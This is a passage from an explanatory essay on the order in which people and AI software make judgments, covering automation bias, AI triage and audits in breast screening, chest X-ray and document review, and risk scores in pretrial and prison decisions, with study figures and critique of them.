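The effect of blinding on recall also depends on how a programme handles disagreement. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of double reading without arbitration, in which blinding raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% and the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Blinded readers disagree more often, and without arbitration those disagreements led to extra recalls, whereas in England arbitrators could dismiss them.

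### Seeing the AI's answer during the first reading

Mammography experiments suggest that AI can reassure readers in a way colleagues in the English study didn't. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS screening programme judged 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with marks from commercial software on the screen. On cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

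On healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This is surprising, but each mark came with a score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have recalled. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which the marks scored only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers flagged it unaided, but only two did so with the software. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, so readers saw its mistakes far more often than they would in practice.

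Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern when radiologists repeated double reading and consensus discussion with AI support. Specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. Half of the women had cancer, so these figures don't apply directly to real screening.

Dratsch and colleagues found larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time.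 These figures don't include unaided reading, so part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

AI support during the reading can still improve accuracy overall, as it did in the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues.

None of these experiments had readers answer before seeing the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 *European Radiology* experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested both orders. Six radiologists judged 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings with a shifted rating (36.1%). When they answered first, they changed a right answer towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

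Answering first therefore gave little protection, if any. With so few readings, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in favour of AI-first to 12 points in favour of answering first. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of answering first, because the AI-first count includes mistakes that radiologists would have made alone, while the answer-first count includes only changes of mind. These radiologists were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, who changed about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

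In a later phase, the AI's rating came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, and both rates fell to between 17% and 18%. The radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But in a study by Cabitza and colleagues, heat maps made radiologists reading knee scans more likely to accept wrong answers. Pesapane and colleagues still suggest an unaided first reading with a written record, although their results don't show that it prevents mistakes.

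### AI as an independent reader

A programme can avoid these effects in the first reading by treating the AI as another blinded reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD study, which did this with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit judged every mammogram without seeing each other's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. No one saw the AI's score or the areas it had outlined until this discussion.

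Because all three judged every mammogram, the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have flagged:

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did, but not all the same ones. It flagged 19 that both radiologists had cleared, and missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have found those 19 cancers but missed eight that only the second radiologist flagged, a net gain of 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%).

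The discussion panel treated flags from the AI differently from flags from colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of 54,991 of the women:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
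| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel recalled 46 women for every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, and found about ten cancers. It recalled 142 for every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, and found about five. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. It also recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared, although only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

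This doesn't prove that the panel should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI flagged. The 22% applies to the cases that looked worst on a second look, and the ones the panel dismissed may have included very few cancers. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may have flagged less obvious signs, which would also lead to fewer recalls.

The panel's scepticism also complicates the estimate for one radiologist and AI. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel knew that two colleagues had cleared it. In a programme with one radiologist, only one colleague would have cleared it, so the panel might recall more women and find more cancers. Dembrower and colleagues think their results probably underestimate the AI for this reason. The hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI in mid-2023, according to a company announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024).

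A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third blinded reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on this arrangement for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI flagged ten cancers that both radiologists had cleared, which raised detection by 9.5%. Cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, so it worked better as an addition to the radiologists than as a replacement.

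### An alert after a radiologist clears the mammogram

Software used in Germany's PRAIM study intervenes earlier, while a radiologist is still working on the case. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists could read each mammogram in their usual software or in a viewer made by the company Vara, which had an alert called the safety net:

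1. The radiologist reads the mammogram and records whether it is suspicious.
2. If the radiologist marks it as unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears and shows the suspicious area.
3. The radiologist looks again and either accepts the alert or keeps the original answer.
4. If either of the woman's two readers considers the mammogram suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her.

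When the alert appears, one radiologist has committed to a normal reading. The other reads the case independently and doesn't see the AI's results unless they also use the viewer. The alert can only add suspicion, because the software never prompts a radiologist to reconsider a mammogram they have flagged.

At least one reader used the viewer for each of 260,739 women. The software rated 3,959 of their mammograms as highly suspicious, and the alert appeared for the 2,233 that a radiologist had cleared. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of these (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Evidently they were still willing to change an answer they had just committed to. But accepting an alert only sent the case to the conference, so they risked little by changing their minds.

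Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The alert responded to one radiologist's answer, and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same cancers anyway.

PRAIM was also only partly human-first. Before radiologists opened a case, their worklist showed a "normal" tag on mammograms that the software classified as clearly unsuspicious, which made up 59% of mammograms in the AI group. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. Tagged cases should be easier, so the difference doesn't prove that radiologists were careless. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may even "exploit automation bias" usefully by discouraging unnecessary recalls.

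The study's raw counts don't support that suggestion. The software also rated the mammograms in the comparison group, but radiologists read those without the viewer and didn't use its tags. Among mammograms that the software rated normal, the recall rate was 1.2% in the AI group and 1.1% in the comparison group. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 such mammograms in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the comparison group. This could mean that the tag led them to overlook some cancers, but the figures are based on only 45 cancers and aren't adjusted for differences between radiologists. If the tag caused the whole gap, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of it, far fewer than the 204 they found after accepting an alert.

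### How far to trust the PRAIM results

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates did not differ significantly (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without).

These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because the study did not assign women to the groups at random. Some radiologists read the mammograms with a "normal" tag in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult cases. This switching put too many healthy women in the AI group, so the researchers replaced their original analysis with one that weighted cases by which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

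| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment may well be right, since the researchers knew how the bias had arisen and several other methods gave similar results. They also ran a placebo test that should have found no effect. It gave an estimate of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a sizeable bias. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. Sweden's MASAI trial did assign women at random, as HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports, but it used AI to decide how many radiologists read each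 mammogram.

More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. The comparison group had no AI, so the study can't show whether an alert after the first answer works better than marks visible from the start.

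### A further check after double reading

AI can also be used after the human readers have reached a final decision. Ng, Oberije and colleagues introduced this at four sites of one screening provider in Hungary (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, 2023). Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. If the decision was not to recall the patient but the AI flagged the case, another radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked.

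In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 flagged cases and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. In an extended pilot that included the same cases, three radiologists each reviewed 1,024 cases. One of them made the final decisions and recalled 22 women, 13 of whom had cancer. For live use, the provider set the AI to flag fewer cases, and only one of the three radiologists reviewed each case. Together they reviewed 1,186 cases from 15,953 women and recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

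The extra recalls thus became less productive in routine use. Having a single reviewer may have contributed, and the original readers were also finding more cancers by then, which left fewer for the AI to find. Ng and colleagues calculate that an even stricter setting would have flagged 457 cases in live use and still led to ten of the 11 cancers.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used the same order in the GEMINI study, with 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Nobody saw the AI's answer until double reading and any arbitration were complete. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall. After a further review, arbitrators recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the review raised detection by 10.4%. It also raised the recall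 rate by 11.3%.

Of these reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, the arbitrators noted that the area looked much the same on the woman's earlier mammograms. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration before the AI's answer appeared. People had decided against recalling these women, then changed their minds after seeing the AI's result.

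De Vries and colleagues also simulated a way to offset the extra work. If the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared a mammogram, the programme would need up to 31% fewer human readings. It would still find the 11 extra cancers, with almost no change in recalls. But the simulation assumes that first readers would be as careful if they knew no colleague would check most of their work.

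### Do people dismiss the AI once they have answered?

The studies can be compared by what happened to cases that people looked at again only because the AI had flagged them:

| | Human answers given before anyone saw the AI's | Cases reviewed | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two blinded readings | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two separate readings | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |
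| Hungary, live use | Double reading and any arbitration | 1,186 | 48 (4%) | 11 |
| GEMINI | Double reading and any arbitration | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 |
| PRAIM safety net | One radiologist's reading | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 |

In the first four studies, only about one flag in 100 led to a cancer diagnosis, so reviewers had good reason to dismiss most of them. PRAIM's alerts yielded about nine cancers per 100. The software raised them only for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, and they could appear when only one radiologist had cleared the case.

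The table suggests that radiologists who had cleared a mammogram themselves were not the hardest to persuade, although they should have been if committing to an answer made people stubborn. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the two original readers sat on the panel with a programme director, and the panel recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. In ScreenTrustCAD, where the panel often consisted of other radiologists, the figure was 5%. This is weak evidence because the programmes differed in software and recall habits, but it gives no sign that a reader's own earlier answer is the main obstacle to persuasion.

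It is still unclear how many of the dismissed flags were right. Some of the women whose flags were dismissed may have had cancers that appeared before their next screening, and the ScreenTrustCAD, PRAIM and GEMINI researchers all planned to follow up such cases.

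## Letting AI filter or reorder cases before people see them

In the five screening studies just compared, radiologists read every mammogram, whatever score the AI gave it. AI can also sort cases before anyone opens them, which is called triage. Triage is a form of the AI-first order even when the software shows readers no scores or marks.

Suppose software scores 1,000 chest X-rays and passes only the 100 most suspicious to a radiologist. The radiologist knows that the software picked each one, and will probably be readier to suspect disease. Hiding the scores doesn't make this a blinded reading, because the radiologist still knows that each X-ray scored high.

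### Three ways to sort cases

The most drastic procedure lets the software clear some cases without anyone reviewing them. If it clears a true case, that case is missed unless a later check finds it. Content moderators often work with this kind of filter and see mainly the posts that software has flagged.

Reordering the queue is milder because people still read every case. The suspicious ones come first, so a wrongly low score delays the reading. The third procedure changes how many people read a case. Every case gets at least one reader, but a patient whose score is wrongly low doesn't get a second opinion.

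### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on changing how many radiologists read each mammogram comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. The trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so most women in the AI group had a single reader.

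The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
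|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. It passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

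The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (338 ÷ 420 and 262 ÷ 355). Women were randomly assigned to the groups, so each group should have had about the same number of cancers, yet 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Apart from any difference due to chance, the extra cancers must be ones that would have stayed hidden for at least two years under standard reading. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because early detection now should leave fewer cancers to find then.

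The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Nobody measured the time saved, but it was probably less than 44%, because the radiologists skipped second readings of the mammograms that looked least suspicious.

### What the readers saw, and when

The fullest account of the procedure is in Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report on its first 80,033 women. Radiologists saw the risk score in the worklist before they opened a case, and again on the monitor while they read it. Mammograms for single and double reading were also in separate lists. In double reading, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

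The software marked suspicious areas only for scores of 8 to 10. It hid the marks at first, and the researchers told radiologists to turn them on at the end of the reading. MASAI was therefore AI-first for the score and close to human-first for the marks, but not fully, because neither paper mentions radiologists recording an answer before they turned on the marks.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score early to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to discourage unnecessary recalls and a high score to make radiologists more alert. They also told radiologists to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 39% of these women.

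Lång and colleagues cite the unchanged false-positive rate as evidence that the scores caused no harmful automation bias. This is weak support, because false alarms could have fallen among low-scoring cases and risen among high-scoring ones, leaving the total the same. Too much trust in low scores would also show up mainly as missed cancers. Interval cancers are better evidence, and they did not increase.

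The interim report also shows how sharply the score separated the women:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The table counts only cancers that radiologists found while knowing the score, so it may make the software look better than it is. It would omit any cancer that a radiologist overlooked because of a low score. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same software gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. The other 55% would have had a single reader in MASAI.

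The trial changed the number of readers, the visibility of the score, the marks and the recall instructions together, so it can't show which changes helped. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms. Comparing women with similar scores should show whether AI support reduced false alarms at low scores and missed cancers at high ones.

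Researchers can't answer that question with simulations, because simulations reuse judgments from radiologists who read the cases unsorted. In one simulation, de Vries and colleagues modelled single reading for some of the women in their Scottish study and estimated that, compared with routine double reading, it would require 44% fewer readings and miss one more cancer. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that triage barely changed cancer detection (a risk ratio of 1.02) and reduced recalls by 11%. Detection stayed steady partly because researchers in each study had set the threshold to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity.

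### People miss more when targets are rare

Sorting cases changes how common targets are in each list, which affects readers even if they never see a score. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare and raise more false alarms when targets are common. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment on simulated baggage screening in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

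There are two likely reasons. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and they give up searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes research suggesting that they inspect less of the image before deciding that nothing is there.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. False alarms were more common in the session (27% against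 20%), but the difference was not significant.

The clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the session knew they were in a study, and no real woman was recalled because of their decisions. The same problem affects the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which half of the women had cancer. Without AI, the radiologists in that study recalled 81% of the women with cancer and cleared 67% of the healthy ones. In the original screening, other radiologists had recalled 61% and cleared 98%. Nobody told the study radiologists how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that cancer was common.

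Some of this shift is sensible, because the list a mammogram is in gives the radiologist useful information. Suppose a spot is suspicious enough to multiply the odds of cancer by 20. About 6 in 1,000 women in the interim MASAI report's AI group had a cancer found at screening, so across the whole group the spot would imply an 11% chance of cancer. The same spot would imply a 61% chance in the list with scores of 10 and a 0.4% chance in the list with scores of 1 to 7.

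But the software may have given the high score because of that spot. The radiologist would then be counting the same evidence twice, as radiologists seem to have done in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

The low-risk list poses the opposite danger, because it is hard to keep searching carefully when there is so little to find. A radiologist who read 5,000 MASAI mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 could expect to find one cancer, and no second radiologist would read those mammograms.

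### What happens when software removes half the cases

Take 10,000 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer. The software removes the 5,000 with the lowest scores, including three of the cancers.

| | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 10,000 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Removed | 5,000 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Left for readers | 5,000 | 57 | 11.4 |

The cancer rate among the remaining mammograms nearly doubles. It could at most double, because even software that removed no cancers would leave 60 among 5,000 mammograms. In general, if the software removes a share *f* of all cases and a share *m* of the true ones, the rate among those left is multiplied by (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *f*).

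Suppose readers find 80% of the cancers they see. They would have found 48 before sorting and now find about 46. To make up the loss, they would have to find 84% of the remaining cancers (48 ÷ 57). The prevalence effect probably won't provide much of that improvement. Evans and colleagues thought the increase in their clinic's share of cancers from 0.3% to 1% was too small to affect readers. Picking out a small high-risk list changes the rate far more. In MASAI, one such list had 72 cancers per 1,000.

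Each cancer the AI filters out goes untreated until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it. But the programme saves 5,000 readings, or 100 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. The radiologists could find many more cancers than the two or so they missed if they use those hours to screen women who would otherwise have waited, but not if the programme employs fewer radiologists instead.

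Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, used 5,136 mammograms from a Turkish screening programme to study removing those with the lowest AI scores before radiologists read them. The lowest-scoring group included 39% of the mammograms without cancer and five of the 105 with it. Radiologists had originally found cancer in only one of those five, so the programme would have missed one of the 68 cancers it detected if the group had been removed.

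Seker and colleagues also simulated a workflow in which one radiologist read all the remaining cases. It needed 69.5% fewer readings than double reading, but 50 percentage points of that came from dropping the second reader and only 19.5 from removing cases. They credited this workflow with finding 100 of the 105 cancers, which assumes that the radiologist would catch every cancer in the remaining cases. Two radiologists had actually caught 67 of those 100.

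The share of chest X-rays that software can remove from human review depends heavily on who is being examined. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found shares from 15% to 99.8%, with an average of 42.3%. The software's average sensitivity was 97.8%, so it would clear about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays without anyone looking at them.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

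Reordering shortens the wait for some cases by lengthening it for others. Suppose eight brain scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and the last one shows a bleed. In order of arrival, a radiologist opens that scan after 42 minutes. If software moves it to the front, the radiologist opens it immediately, but the other seven patients each wait six minutes longer, for a total of 42 minutes. This is worthwhile if the bleed is urgent and the other cases are not. But if the software misses a bleed in the third scan and moves two later scans ahead of it, the patient with the missed bleed waits 12 minutes longer than they would have without AI.

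Results from urgent care vary widely. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites an emergency setting where the average time to report a brain haemorrhage fell only from 75 to 69 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites a deployment where the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. It also describes a stroke service where patients with a blocked artery reached treatment 23 minutes sooner. The gain presumably depends on how long the scan would otherwise have waited. Emergency scans are often near the front of the queue already, whereas an unexpected finding on a routine scan may wait for days. For incidental lung clots in cancer patients, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a reduction in delay from several days to 91 minutes.

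Faster reports matter only if they lead to faster treatment. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a hospital where the average stay for patients with brain haemorrhage fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after it adopted AI triage, but other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the drop.

A randomised trial avoided that problem, though it tested X-rays requested by family doctors, not emergency scans. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly turned AI reordering on or off each day at five English hospital trusts. Across 93,326 X-rays, reordering cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis barely differed (44 days against 46).

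The X-ray report wasn't the main bottleneck, since patients in England typically waited about 15 days for a chest CT. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. If a hospital reorders its X-ray queue without changing the next step, patients may just start waiting for a CT sooner.

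Reordering also can't help if the radiologist disagrees with the software. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer in the trial, 53 had an X-ray that the AI had classified as abnormal and the radiologist as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had classified as abnormal.

### Ranking documents and research abstracts

People who search large collections of text often combine reordering with removal. A team reviewing medical research may start with 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. The reviewers label a few, and software learns from those labels, ranks the rest and updates the ranking as they label more. Lawyers use the same method to sort documents for a court case and call it technology-assisted review.

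At first this only changes the order. It becomes removal when the reviewers stop before the end. Suppose they stop after 3,000 abstracts, having found 190 of the 200. They have saved 70% of the reading and found 95% of the relevant abstracts. (People in this field call that percentage "recall", which has nothing to do with calling patients back.)

The ranking shows the software's prediction as clearly as a score would. Reviewers know that the first abstracts are promising and that later ones probably aren't, so the prevalence effect could make them too generous early on and careless later. Their mistakes also feed back into the ranking. If a reviewer wrongly rejects an early abstract about an unusual treatment, the software may rank similar abstracts too low for anyone to read. Having two people label the first abstracts without seeing each other's answers reduces that risk.

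A common stopping rule is to quit after a long run of irrelevant abstracts, perhaps 100. This works if the ranking is good, because the next abstracts should be the most promising ones left. But if the software has misjudged a whole group of relevant abstracts and put them at the bottom, the reviewers will miss them. To check for this, they have to read a random sample of the unread abstracts.

### Auditing the removed cases

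In an audit, people judge a random sample of the removed cases. If the sample contains no true cases, there may still be some among the rest, but we can estimate an upper limit on their rate. If a proportion *p* of the removed cases are true, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the audit can't rule out with 95% confidence, which is about 3 ÷ *n*.

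| Clean cases in the sample | Highest plausible rate | True cases among 100,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

If the sample contains one true case, the limit is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and with two it is about 6.3 ÷ *n*.

Even a low rate of relevant cases in the removed pile can mean a serious loss, because the pile is usually large. If the reviewers check 300 of their 7,000 unread abstracts and find none relevant, up to 1% of the pile, or 70 abstracts, could be relevant. They have found 190 relevant abstracts, so their sensitivity might be as low as 73% (190 ÷ 260). To be confident of having missed no more than ten, they would need to check about 2,100 and find none relevant. The number needed would be slightly smaller because the sample would be a large part of the pile.

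Screening for a rare disease is harder to audit. In the mammogram example, only 0.6 removed cases per 1,000 had cancer. To show that the rate is no higher than that, auditors would have to check 5,000 removed mammograms and find no cancer, and 5,000 is as many as the software removed. A programme can pool its audits over several years, or match the removed cases against a cancer registry, as MASAI's researchers did to find interval cancers. A registry also includes cancers that auditors would have missed, but only once they have been diagnosed some other way.

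Auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only 70% of the cancers in front of them, as the radiologists did in the clinic studied by Evans and colleagues, finding none in 3,000 cases puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.14% instead of 0.1%. They may miss more if they know that the software has cleared every case. Mixing the sampled cases into an ordinary worklist without labels is better, because readers then judge them like any others. Adding some known cancers shows how many the auditors miss, and Evans and colleagues suggest making this a routine quality check.

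An audit can also sample more heavily just below the software's cut-off, where missed cases are likely to be most common, and then weight the results to represent the whole pile. It should still include some of the lowest-scoring cases, because a true case there means that the software's score was far off, and lowering the cut-off slightly wouldn't have caught it.

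## Courts and risk assessment: deciding before seeing the score

It is hard to test whether judges should see a risk score before or after deciding on pretrial release, because nobody finds out what the people kept in jail would have done if released. A screening programme, by contrast, can check later whether a woman whose mammogram the software cleared had cancer. Most of the direct evidence on when judges should see the score comes from members of the public judging defendants online.

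### How a score reaches the judge

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest. It uses nine facts about the defendant, mostly their criminal history, to rate the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest on a scale of 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation on release and bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court commissioners who make these decisions don't have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

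Commissioners there decide at a hearing, and the prosecutor and the defence lawyer see the score too. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where judges instead made the first decision alone on a website, using the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, any criminal records they chose to look up, and the PSA.

The website could easily hide the score until the judge had entered a provisional decision with a reason. At a hearing, hiding the score from the commissioner alone would achieve little, because either lawyer could mention it. The court would have to withhold the score from everyone until the commissioner had heard the arguments and recorded a decision, and then let the lawyers respond to it.

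The Associated Press (2019) reported on a Dane County hearing in which Commissioner Brian Asmus had to decide whether to require cash bail from a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and went along with the PSA, releasing the man. A record of his view before he saw the score could have shown whether the score settled the matter or he was already leaning toward release.

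In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of reoffending. They see the system's rating and then confirm or modify it, without first giving their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual sequence in the public sector. It cites a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

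These figures don't prove that officials defer too much. The 3.2% apparently covers ratings at every risk level, and officials may be right to agree that most inmates are low risk. But a colleague has to validate any change to a rating, which gives officials a reason to keep ratings they doubt.

### Judging guilt before or after seeing the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues tested the order of human and AI judgment with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the last.

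One group rated the probability of guilt in each case as high, medium or low, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgment after the rating was removed from the screen. Both groups had read the statements before the AI's rating appeared, so the second group's procedure was closer to concurrent display than to a strict AI-first order.

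| Correct when the AI was wrong | Judged first (74 people) | AI's rating first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Answer with the rating on the screen | 43% | 34% |

The study's main result, the gap between 66% and 37%, compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had. It shows that the wrong rating made people less accurate. Whether judging first prevented this depends on the groups' final answers. The judge-first group was correct 43% of the time with the rating on the screen, and the other group was correct 37% of the time with the rating off the screen. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 points in favour of seeing the rating first to 22 points in favour of judging first.

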